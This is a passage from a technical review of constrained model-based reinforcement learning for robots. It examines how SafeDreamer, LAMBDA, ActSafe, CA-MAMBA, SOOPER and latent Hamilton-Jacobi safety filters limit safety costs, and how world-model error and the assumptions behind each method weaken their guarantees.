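Planning over 15 steps cannot take account of a hazard further away. The second variant, OSRP-Lag, therefore adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a price on cost. It turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J^R_\phi(\pi) - \lambda\big(J^C_\phi(\pi) - b\big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ penalizes costly trajectories more heavily. In OSRP-Lag, this penalty affects only how the planner ranks trajectories that have already passed the safety test, which it does by $J^R_\phi - \lambda J^C_\phi$ instead of $J^R_\phi$. The cost term includes the cost critic's estimate of costs after step 15, so a trajectory that ends on course for a distant pillar ranks lower.

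Planning before every action is slow. The third variant, BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning), instead trains a safe actor on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, as DreamerV3 does, and the actor then picks actions directly. Its multiplier rises or falls with the imagined cost return $\hat C$, by the rule

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \mu_k(\hat C - b)\big),$$

where $\mu_k$ is a step size that never decreases. The actor's loss also contains the square of the excess $\hat C - b$, which makes this an augmented Lagrangian method.

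The $\hat C$ in this rule is the sum of the cost returns over the imagined steps, not a plain estimate of an episode's cost. Huang and colleagues use the sum instead of the average because they found that it brought the policy closer to zero cost. A sum over 15 steps is 15 times the average, so the same $b$ becomes 15 times as strict. The budget therefore works more as a setting to adjust until cost is low than as a guaranteed limit.

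### What real costs correct

Real costs enter all three variants through the training data. The agent records the cost of each real step, and the decoder learns to reproduce it. If the robot hits a vase and the model did not predict the collision, later training can correct the error. The cost critic learns from imagined rollouts, so real costs reach it only through the model.

OSRP-Lag also uses real episodes to enforce the limit. After each one, a controller compares the episode's total cost with the limit and sets the multiplier $\lambda$ from the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest increase in cost. BSRP-Lag doesn't make this comparison, so if its model predicts too little cost, its multiplier also stays too low.

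How much feedback from real episodes can achieve is clearest for a simple multiplier, $\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0, \lambda_k + \alpha(C_k - d))$, where $C_k$ is the real cost of episode $k$ and $d$ the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, show that over $K$ episodes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (C_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\alpha K} .$$

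Each update raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by at least $\alpha(C_k - d)$, so the total cost above the limit $d$ is at most the total rise in $\lambda$ divided by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, if $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 5 over 1,000 episodes, the average excess is at most 0.5 per episode. If $\lambda$ settles, the long-run average cost meets the limit no matter how inaccurate the world model is.

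This is a statement about the real environment, but a weak one. Like any limit on average cost, it allows single episodes that cost far more. The correction also comes after the episode that made it necessary, and the inequality does not determine when the multiplier will settle. The inequality also does not apply to OSRP-Lag as published, because Huang and colleagues cap the multiplier at 0.1. With their settings, an episode that costs 3 against a limit of 2 is enough to reach the cap, so an episode that costs 50 has no stronger effect.

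Shmueli and Shperberg also construct a case in which the multiplier never settles. An agent chooses between a safe action with no reward and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1. The cost never appeared in its model's training data, and the model predicts zero cost for both actions. Real episodes keep exceeding the limit, so the multiplier grows forever. The agent keeps choosing the unsafe action because the multiplier times a predicted cost of zero is zero.

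### Results from camera images

The main experiments use five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer collection of tasks like those in Safety Gym. In four, a simple robot called Point must reach goals, push a box or press buttons, and in the fifth a three-wheeled car must reach goals. Contact with hazards, pillars, vases or moving obstacles adds cost. The agents see images from a front and a rear camera. Huang and colleagues used both views to give the planners more information. The rear view also means that a hazard behind the robot won't be missing from the latent state just because the front camera can't see it.

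Each agent trained for 2 million steps in each of five runs and was then evaluated over 10 episodes of 1,000 steps without further learning. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained agent based on the first Dreamer, at 94.3% lower cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost, so it was not avoiding cost by keeping the robot still, which incurs none in these tasks.

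Huang and colleagues describe the final cost as "nearly zero". The average costs per episode they report for BSRP-Lag on three other benchmarks give an idea of what that can mean.

| Task | BSRP-Lag | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, cost for skidding | 0.04 | 580.1 (DreamerV3) |
| FormulaOne, cost for touching barriers | 0.43 | 56.4 (DreamerV3) |
| MetaDrive, cost for collisions and leaving the road | 2.2 | 14.1 (an agent with a penalty in its reward) |

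In Car-Racing, every step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, so an average cost of 0.04 per episode means at most 4% of episodes contained a skid. In MetaDrive, the car reached its destination in all 10 tests, but it spent an average of 2.2 steps per episode in a collision or off the road. Huang and colleagues call this a safe policy, although an average of 2.2 could mean there was a violation in every episode.

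Even measuring no violations would leave much doubt, because a policy with a 26% chance of a violation per episode has none in 10 episodes about 5% of the time. Pooling the five runs gives 50 episodes, but they come from five different policies.

The evaluation also leaves out what happened during training. Huang and colleagues track this as a cost rate, which is the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. Even a rate of 0.001 adds up to a cost of 2,000 over 2 million steps. They report safe behaviour from early in training, but they list as a limitation that the agent learns each task from scratch and incurs "substantial costs" every time. The first data come from a random policy, which has no protection.

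### Was model error the obstacle?

Huang and colleagues write that earlier agents such as Safe SLAC did not do as well as SafeDreamer because inaccurate world models kept them from reducing cost below a certain level. What is known about Safe SLAC makes this explanation doubtful. If it were right, it would be direct evidence that world-model error causes violations.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) build Safe SLAC around a latent model that predicts images, rewards and costs, but they use the model only to infer the latent state from images. The agent does not plan in the model or train on imagined rollouts, and its critics learn from recorded real sequences, so prediction errors do not build up over a rollout. The latent state could still lack something important, or the cost critic could be wrong,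 but a better transition predictor would not directly fix either problem.

The multiplier is at least as plausible a cause. Hogewind and colleagues set it from real episode costs because they found the cost critic's estimates too biased for the agent to learn safe policies. They report that the result is sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. In one task, the agent stayed slightly above its budget until they tripled the rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$. However, their table of settings gives the rate as $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a hundred times the default in their text, and Huang and colleagues list the same value for their comparison. Whichever value the code used, Huang and colleagues do not report a new search for the rate, although they lowered the budget from 25 to 2 and had the agent repeat each action four times instead of two.

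The two agents also apply the shared budget of 2 differently. Safe SLAC's multiplier compares it with the real cost of an episode, so the pressure to reduce cost ends once episodes cost about 2. SafeDreamer's planner rejects almost any plan with predicted contact, and BSRP-Lag compares the same number with a sum 15 times the average. Huang and colleagues' tests on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 show that a lower limit brings BSRP-Lag's cost closer to zero, usually with some loss of reward. Part of SafeDreamer's advantage may therefore come from a stricter limit.

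Huang and colleagues' ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of the agent, are relevant to whether model error caused the violations but do not settle it. Without the loss for reconstructing images, reward rose more slowly on PointGoal1 and cost did not fall. On PointGoal2, cost fell further with a larger random part $z_t$ in the latent state. Both results are consistent with the agent needing a latent state that records where the hazards are. But the actor and the critics use the same latent state, so each change also affects how well they learn, and the slower rise in reward suggests that it did. Huang and colleagues report a "correlation" between reconstruction and cost prediction. To show that model error was the cause, they would have had to compare predicted with real cost for each agent and check that the violations occurred where the predictions were too low. Both ablations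 were on SafeDreamer, so they provide little evidence about Safe SLAC.

One baseline plans with the constrained cross-entropy method in the true simulator, so its dynamics have no error, but it still struggled to avoid safety violations on PointButton1, where obstacles move. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic. The baseline also sampled only 150 sequences instead of 500, which may have contributed.

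Goodall and Belardinelli found a similar problem when they added an augmented Lagrangian penalty to DreamerV3 as a baseline for RECREG. On PointGoal1, the penalty reduced the violation rate from 5.6% to 1.1%, while their earlier shield, AMBS, reached 0.4%. They think the penalty probably did worse because it fluctuates during training.

### Later constrained agents

Most successors change how the agent learns but keep the form of the constraint. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) train a version of SafeDreamer on recorded data and then fine-tune it on new tasks, including trajectory planning with a real robot arm. They argue that a Lagrangian penalty still leaves some chance of violation, and replace it with what they call hard constraints, which require the policy to keep predicted future cost at zero in states where the cost critic predicts none. These constraints apply to the predictions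 of a learned critic, and the equations still compute expected cost over the model's transitions. They warn that prediction errors on unfamiliar tasks increase the risk.

*PIGDreamer* (2025) gives the critics privileged information during training: facts about the simulated scene that the camera does not show. This may improve their estimates of danger, but the actor and critics still learn only from sequences that world models generate. In *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a driving agent learns from recorded data through DreamerV3 rollouts with predicted costs, and a separate network predicts how safe each imagined state is. Both methods shape the policy with a safety signal that comes from inside the model.

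Shmueli and Shperberg's agent, CA-MAMBA, does come with a theorem about real cost. It controls teams of agents and reads numerical observations instead of images, but its world model is an RSSM with a cost predictor like SafeDreamer's. For a fixed policy, they split the gap between real and imagined cost over $H$ steps exactly:

$$J_C - \hat J_C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

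Here $B_c(t)$ is the amount by which real cost exceeds predicted cost at step $t$, and $B_V(t)$ is the error in predicting the next latent state, measured by its effect on the predicted cost of the remaining steps. Both are averages over the situations that the real system visits. The equation holds even if the latent state has lost part of the history, which is an advantage over Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, which assumes that the latent state keeps everything relevant.

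Turning the equation into a guarantee requires an upper limit on the transition error. At the 14 steps that CA-MAMBA imagines, an average total variation distance above 0.16 makes the resulting bound larger than any gap that could occur. The best upper estimates Shmueli and Shperberg could get from their training data were around 0.7 per agent. The model therefore can't be certified from this data, but the estimates don't show that it is bad, because they would be above zero even for a perfect model.

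Unlike Huang and colleagues, though, they could measure the gap between predicted and real cost. The model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. It underestimated the real cost by 33% in a simulated StarCraft battle, where cost is mostly the number of units lost, and by 35% for a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In the battle, the cost predictor was off by less than 1% on recorded states, but the predicted transitions led to states whose predicted cost was too low. This ties the error to the dynamics more directly than SafeDreamer's ablations do, although for the running robot the measured one-step errors were too small to account for the gap.

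An agent whose multiplier follows imagined cost, as BSRP-Lag's does, would be subject to this error. If the model misses a third of the cost, an imagined cost of 2 corresponds to a real cost of 3. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore set CA-MAMBA's multiplier from the cost measured in real episodes, and tested imagined cost as the alternative. For the running robot with a limit of 25, real cost ended at 17 when the multiplier followed measured cost and at 87 when it followed imagined cost. With a limit of 5, both versions exceeded the limit on average, at 18 and 29, and in the battle the difference between them was within the variation between runs. Each setting had only three runs, so these results are suggestive at most.

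Feedback from real costs did not make training safe either. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA's average cost was 83 after 800,000 steps and 17 after a million. Shmueli and Shperberg write that a system that cannot tolerate a single violation would also need a shield.

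## LAMBDA and ActSafe: pessimism over several plausible models

Costs measured in real episodes correct an over-optimistic world model only after the harm has occurred. A group around Yarden As at ETH Zurich tries to allow for the error beforehand, with agents that learn several world models from the same data and use the differences between them to make the cost estimate pessimistic. LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), was the first of these agents to work from camera images. The group proved a safety theorem for a successor, ActSafe.

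### Five models and one budget

Many settings of an RSSM's weights fit the recorded data about equally well. The posterior is the probability distribution over those settings given the data. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of models that remain plausible and $d$ is the cost budget, LAMBDA would ideally solve

$$\max_\pi \max_{p \in \mathcal P} J^R(\pi, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal P} J^C(\pi, p) \le d .$$

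The inner maximisation would require searching every plausible network, which As and colleagues call "intractable". LAMBDA therefore approximates the posterior with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which fits a normal distribution to the weights that an optimiser passes through during training. LAMBDA draws five sets of weights from this distribution, runs the policy in imagination under each, and keeps the highest cost and the highest reward. An augmented Lagrangian, which SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag also uses, then pushes the highest cost towards the budget.

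Suppose the budget is 25 and the five models make these predictions for one policy:

| Sampled model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 14 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 33 |
| Predicted reward | 11 | 16 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

The average cost is 22, so an agent that averaged the models would accept the policy. LAMBDA takes the cost to be 33 and changes the policy to reduce it. It uses model 2's reward of 16, although no single model predicts both that reward and a cost of 33. Optimism about reward leads the agent to try behaviour with uncertain results, where it learns most from new data, and pessimism about cost limits this exploration.

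After more training, the five predicted costs might be 9, 12, 15, 17 and 24. The policy now passes, but its real cost could still be 30.

### Does the worst model bound the real cost?

LAMBDA's justification assumes that the set of plausible models contains the true dynamics. If it does, the highest cost over the whole set is at least the real cost. The highest cost over five sampled models does not guarantee this bound. In the best case, the posterior is exactly right and the real environment is statistically one more draw from it. The real cost of a policy chosen without reference to the five samples is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the six costs, so it exceeds all five estimates with probability 1/6 (about 17%). Reducing this to 5% takes 19 models. Training also favours policies with low costs in the sampled models, which can raise the probability of underestimating the real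 cost.

The best case is unlikely, because the models share an architecture and a dataset. If no recorded episode contains a vase, all five may predict zero cost for driving into one. Suppose a policy's real cost is 30 and every model underestimates it by 10, with an additional random error of about 1.5 (one standard deviation). The highest of five estimates will typically be near 22, and the highest of 100 near 24, both within the budget of 25. Drawing more models helps expose the errors that differ between them but does not correct the error they share.

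Some evidence suggests that errors do line up in this way. Nearly all of Shmueli and Shperberg's runs underestimated cost, and Berger and colleagues saw disagreement shrink.

In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), As, Krause and Sukhija again assume that the true model lies in the set, but they concede that this is "challenging to verify" in many real settings. They add that the worst-case constraint still makes the agent robust to model inaccuracies, which is a weaker but more defensible claim than a bound.

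### Why LAMBDA exceeded its budget

Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on Safety Gym from pixels, with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They measured the trained agent's cost and the average cost per step over all of training, for which the budget corresponds to 0.025. They report state-of-the-art results in sample efficiency and constraint violation.

The 2024 paper reports less favourable training results for LAMBDA, which needed roughly 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to meet the budget on versions of three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles. According to As and colleagues, the paper's own agent, CERL, stayed within the budget throughout. Like LAMBDA, CERL evaluates each policy under the worst of several models, but it uses a different optimiser and an ensemble of RSSMs instead of SWAG samples.

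That optimiser, LBSGD, adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective, a penalty that grows without bound as the pessimistic cost approaches the budget. It also takes shorter steps near the boundary. An augmented Lagrangian lets the policy exceed the budget and then increases the penalty for doing so. As and colleagues believe that LBSGD "plays a crucial role" in CERL's safety, and a later experiment supports this. When they gave ActSafe the augmented Lagrangian from LAMBDA, it failed to stay within the budget during training, even though it had the same initial data as the version with LBSGD.

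LAMBDA's violations could therefore mean either that its worst-case estimates were too low or that the optimiser failed to bring those estimates under the budget. The published results report only real costs, so they do not show which explanation is correct.

### The premises of ActSafe's theorem

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs while learning has a real expected cost within the budget. The next state is $f^*(s,a)$ plus noise, where $f^*$ is unknown, and the agent observes the state directly. The theorem has these premises:

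1. The dynamics $f^*$ and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state or action changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The policies are continuous as well.
2. The noise is independent from step to step and normally distributed with a fixed variance.
3. Each component of $f^*$ belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions that a chosen kernel defines, and has a norm of at most $B$. The norm measures how complicated a function is, so this premise lets the agent generalise from limited data.
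4. The agent starts with at least one policy that really is safe.

The calibrated uncertainty that the proof needs follows from the third premise if the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a mean prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ after $n$ episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every component $j$ of the true dynamics then satisfies

$$|f^*_j(s,a) - \mu_{n,j}(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$$

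for all states, actions and episodes at once, where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the bound. This is a much stronger condition than "calibrated" usually implies. As and colleagues point to recalibration methods for neural networks, but a bound that covers 95% of transitions on average would still miss about 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

Once the true dynamics are inside the bounds, the proof is short. Let $P_n(\pi)$ be the highest expected cost of policy $\pi$ under any model in the plausible set. The true dynamics are one of those models, so the real cost is at most $P_n(\pi)$. ActSafe admits a new policy $\pi$ only if some policy $\pi'$ that it already counts as safe satisfies

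$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d ,$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on how much the real costs of the two policies can differ. The new policy's real cost is then at most $d$, and the argument repeats from the initial safe policies onwards. To enlarge the safe set, the agent runs those safe policies about which the model is most uncertain.

The theorem also guarantees that the agent eventually finds a policy that is nearly optimal among the safe policies it can reach. The number of episodes this takes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length. For episodes of 1,000 steps, that factor alone is $10^{18}$.

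### From the theorem to images

The agent that learns from images departs from nearly all of this.

| In the theorem | In the image-based agent |
|---|---|
| The agent observes the state | It infers an RSSM latent state from images |
| Dynamics have a bounded norm | Neural networks, without an established bound |
| The cost is known and Lipschitz | The agent predicts it, and in Safety Gym it jumps from 0 to 1 at a hazard's edge |
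| The plausible set contains the truth | A finite ensemble of RSSMs |
| The highest cost over the set meets the budget | Average cost plus a penalty for disagreement meets it |
| The agent has a safe starting policy | It collects data for 200,000 steps before its costs count |

The agent clearly meets only one of the premises, that its policy is continuous. The jump in cost matters less in the practical version, which drops $D$ and tests the pessimistic cost of each policy directly. That test is sound even if the cost isn't smooth, as long as the set of models contains the true dynamics. But in the practical version the set is a handful of networks, so the premise, read literally, requires one of them to match the true dynamics exactly.

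The agent doesn't compute the highest cost over these networks either. At each imagined step it picks one member's prediction at random, and it replaces the worst case by

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the ensemble's disagreement about the next latent state. If the predicted cost is 18 and the disagreement adds up to 4, then $\lambda = 1$ gives 22 and the policy passes a budget of 25. With $\lambda = 2$ the total is 26 and it fails. The formula gives an upper bound for a suitable $\lambda$, but As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

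A value that theory would support can be very large. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, derive one for a closely related penalty:

$$\lambda = \bar C \, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \, \frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma} .$$

Here $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost per step, $d_s$ is the number of state dimensions and $\sigma$ is the noise level. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $d_s = 4$, $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this comes to about 3,000. Few policies would pass such a test unless the models agreed almost perfectly.

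The penalty also doesn't account for errors in the cost predictor. Wendl and colleagues add a separate term for uncertainty about cost when they extend their proof to learned costs, but ActSafe's image version has no such term. If the ensemble agrees that the robot will end up beside a vase and the cost predictor wrongly returns zero there, the pessimistic cost is also zero. All the ensemble members predict from the same latent state, so none can account for a hazard that the encoder left out.

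As and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the two versions, describing their high-dimensional agent as applying the key concepts "heuristically". They also say that safety with a randomly initialised neural network is impractical without prior knowledge. The 2024 paper on CERL goes further and calls a theoretical guarantee of safe exploration "practically impossible" in general, because LBSGD needs conditions, such as unbiased gradient estimates, that a real agent can hardly meet.

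### Costs during training and afterwards

The experiments closest to the theorem use Gaussian processes and direct readings of the state. On a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe ran ten learning episodes and incurred no safety cost. A version that planned with only the mean prediction did incur costs, as did OPAX, which explores without a safety limit. ActSafe earned less reward than either on the swing-up task. The cost results are good evidence that pessimism helps on small systems, although even here the implementation took the highest cost over a sample of imagined trajectories, not over the full set of plausible models.

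As and colleagues also tested ActSafe with image inputs on three Safety Gym tasks, using 5 million training steps and the same budget of 25. All the agents had the warm-up, which made up 4% of the data. After it, ActSafe broke the constraint much less often than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, while earning slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In harder versions with sparse rewards, ActSafe broke the constraint once. It also broke the constraint far less often than OPAX when controlling a humanoid robot that had to walk between poles, with a third-person camera view as input.

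Each cost estimate in Safety Gym is an average over 50 episodes, and the plots average these estimates over ten runs. A curve can therefore stay below the cost limit of 25 even when individual runs exceed it.

The results for BSRP-Lag also conflict. SafeDreamer reports that it matched LAMBDA's reward at far lower cost, whereas As and colleagues found that it generally did worse than LAMBDA on both reward and cost. SafeDreamer used a cost budget of 2 rather than 25, which may explain part of the difference. Each group also ran the other's agent in its own setup.

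One image experiment tested pessimism under a deliberate change of dynamics. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then continued in another with different motor gearing or floor damping. Without LBSGD and pessimism, it did not always stay within the budget after the switch. Pessimism helped, but sometimes lowered reward. This makes it plausible that the penalty detects useful signs of model error. However, the experiment had five runs per setting and did not compare predicted cost with real cost, so it cannot establish that the penalised cost was an upper bound on the real cost.

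### Later work by the same group

*SPiDR* (2025) does compare predicted and real cost, though for simulators and not for learned image models. It builds on domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many copies of a simulator with different physical parameters. On every task, plain domain randomisation underestimated the cost in the test environment. SPiDR adds a penalty where the copies predict different next states, much as ActSafe does, and avoids the underestimate that made the plain version unsafe. However, engineers ensure that the copies differ by choosing the range of friction or motor strength, while nothing guarantees a similar spread in an ensemble that learns from one dataset.

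The 2026 paper relies less on the model. Its agent, SOOPER, can fall back on a conservative policy from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, it adds the real cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the conservative policy. With a budget of 25, a real cost of 12 and an estimate of 9 total 21, so the agent takes the action. If the real cost is 18 and the estimate is 8, the total is 26, so it switches to the conservative policy. (The full method also discounts later costs.) Past costs are measured, so model error can affect only the estimate of future cost.

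SOOPER's theorem still assumes a calibrated model and a fallback policy that is safe under every model initially considered plausible. In practice, SOOPER again estimates uncertainty from the spread of a neural ensemble, and Wendl and colleagues found this estimate reliable in their experiments. Their guarantee, like ActSafe's, concerns expected cost, so they call for future work on constraints that hold with high probability in particular states.

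Only one of Wendl and colleagues' tasks uses images. A cart has to swing up a pole while staying between two lines, and the agent sees three consecutive 64 by 64 pixel greyscale images. It learns its dynamics model on the output of an encoder already trained under slightly different physics. SOOPER met the constraint throughout, but only the dynamics had shifted, not the scene's appearance, so the task barely tested the encoder. SOOPER also stayed within its limit over five runs on a real race car, using measurements from a motion-capture system.

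Outside the group, Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues (2025) judge in *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters* that policies from constrained model-based learning often fail to meet strict safety requirements during training. Their agent, CASE, adds a safety filter to reduce violations.

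## Latent safety filters: reachability analysis in imagination

SafeDreamer, LAMBDA and ActSafe build a cost limit into the policy that performs the task. A latent safety filter enforces safety separately from that policy. It uses the world model to identify states from which failure is unavoidable, and overrides the robot's controller just before the robot reaches one. The controller can be a trained policy or a person with a joystick. Nakamura and colleagues based the first such filter on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control theory method for systems with known dynamics.

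### Where failure becomes unavoidable

Reachability analysis starts from a margin function $\ell(s)$, and the failure set is the set of states $s$ where $\ell(s) < 0$. For a car near a pillar, $\ell$ could be the distance to the pillar's surface, counted as negative inside the pillar. The unsafe set contains the failure set and the states from which failure is inevitable, such as when a fast car is a few centimetres from the pillar and heading straight at it.

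The safety value $V(s)$ is the lowest margin that lies ahead if the agent acts as well as it can. If action $a$ takes the system from $s$ to $f(s,a)$, the value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

Because $V$ uses a minimum instead of a sum of costs, many safe steps cannot make up for one failure. The unsafe set contains the states where $V(s) < 0$. Outside it, a fallback policy that always picks the action with the highest next value keeps the value from falling. If the dynamics and $V$ are exact, a system that starts at $V \ge 0$ therefore never enters the failure set.

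Suppose a robot arm holds an open bag of sweets by its closed end, and the world has only three states:

| State | Margin $\ell$ | Where the actions lead | Value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 1 | Gentle pull: resting. Sharp pull: tipping | 1 |
| Tipping | 0.5 | Every action: spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Every action: spilled | −1 |

We can find the values by hand by starting with $V = \ell$ and applying the equation to each state. Resting gives $\min\{1, \max(1, 0.5)\} = 1$, tipping gives $\min\{0.5, -1\} = -1$, and spilled gives $\min\{-1,-1\} = -1$. A second pass changes nothing. The failure set contains only the spilled state, but the unsafe set also contains tipping. A filter that checked only the margin would allow the sharp pull, because no sweets have left the bag yet in the tipping state.

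The equation has other solutions, though. Setting $V = -0.5$ for the resting state also works, since $\min\{1, \max(-0.5, -1)\} = -0.5$, and so does any other number from −1 to 1. Starting from $V = \ell$ avoids the wrong solutions, but a neural network starts from random values. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) traces the problem to the update not being a contraction. A contraction brings any two candidate solutions closer together, which leaves only one.

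Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored the contraction with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $V = 1$ is the only solution for the resting state. The value of the tipping state becomes $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.85$, so it remains in the unsafe set.

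### The latent version

A grid with 100 points per dimension needs a million points for a car described by its position and heading, and a trillion for a system with six dimensions. For the latent state, with its hundreds of dimensions, Nakamura and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to approximate the solution of

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\; \max_{a} \mathbb{E}_{\hat z' \sim p(\cdot \mid z,a)}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

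where $\ell_\mu$ is a failure classifier, $p$ is the world model's transition predictor, and training adds the discount as above. At each real step, the filter works by a switching rule:

1. The encoder turns the current images into $z$.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z'$ under the proposed action.
3. If $V(\hat z') > \varepsilon$, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the fallback policy's action.

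In theory $\varepsilon$ could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on a real arm to allow for errors.

This procedure differs from exact reachability in four ways, even with a perfect world model. The failure set contains only what the classifier flags, so a kind of spill it misses does not count as a failure.

Because the equation takes an expectation over next states, a positive value also does not rule out failure when the model's transitions are random, even if the solution is exact. Suppose the tipping bag spills with probability 25% and otherwise settles back to resting. The expected next value is $0.25 \times (-1) + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.5$, so tipping has a value of 0.5. The filter would allow the sharp pull even with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and would allow it again each time the bag settled.

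Discounting makes the values too optimistic, because failures far in the future count for less. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 afterwards, the value $n$ steps before the failure is $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With the published $\gamma$ of 0.9999, this stays negative up to 6,931 steps ahead, or nearly eight minutes at the real arm's 15 steps per second, so the error is negligible here. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that discounting makes the values conservative instead when the task also requires reaching a target.

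The remaining approximation is the value function, and its errors have no such limit. A network learns it from short imagined rollouts (25 steps in the car test below), which start from encoded real images so that they don't drift too far from the training data. If the value function returns 0.6 for a state from which failure is unavoidable, the filter lets the robot enter it, however good the world model is. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), which trains filters in a similar way, reports results from each model's best checkpoint because of instabilities in this training.

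So even the guarantee relative to the model holds only if the solver finds the optimum, and in a model with random transitions it concerns expected values. Nakamura and colleagues write that even with the optimum, the robot would only try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They also say that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors.

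### Comparisons with filters that know the true state

In one test, Nakamura and colleagues could measure these errors against an exact answer. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and has to avoid a circular obstacle with a half-metre radius. Its state has only three dimensions, so a grid solver can compute the true unsafe set. The latent filter gets camera images and the car's heading, and learns its world model from 2,000 trajectories of random steering. A reference filter gets the true state, dynamics and margin function, but learns its value function with the same reinforcement-learning software and settings as the latent filter.

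This design separates the solver's errors from the world model's, which would be impossible if the latent filter were compared only with the grid solution. The reference filter has no world model, so its mistakes must come from the solver. The latent filter has solver errors too, and Nakamura and colleagues attribute any further loss of quality to the learned world model, which here includes the failure classifier.

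They used the F1 score to measure how well each filter separated safe from unsafe states. This score combines the share of safe states recognised with the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct. They then ran each fallback policy from 250 starting states from which the exact controller avoids the obstacle. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison for a car with continuous steering and a world model that learns from images alone.

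| Test | Input to the filter | F1 score | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | True state | 0.987 | 246 of 250 (98.4%) |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Images and heading | 0.984 | 240 of 250 (96%) |
| Agrawal and colleagues | True state | 0.987 | 96.0% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Images | 0.980 | 90.8% |

Using the world model reduces performance only slightly in the first test and somewhat more in the second. But small differences are not necessarily due to world-model error. In the first test, the image-based filter misclassified 1.4% of the truly unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the filter with the true state. Images cannot contain more information about the car than its exact state, so variation in the solver, or the different shape of the two margin functions, must account for some of the gap.

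The F1 score is also a poor measure of how well the fallback policy works. The image-based filter wrongly classified only 0.3% of all states as safe, yet its policy hit the obstacle from 4% of the starts. The learned policy can fail to find a safe action even when one exists.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares a filter that uses the full state with one that uses a world model's latent state. A planner pushes a ball through a simulated maze in which a block can appear anywhere, and the filter brakes the ball if it rejects a push. Each filter uses a classifier trained on simulated outcomes, rather than a value function from imagined rollouts, to predict whether the ball would touch something during the push or while braking afterwards. Conformal prediction sets the classifier's threshold so that it accepts a hazardous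 action at most 2% of the time. At this level, the full-state filter refused 26% of safe actions and the latent-state filter refused 30%.

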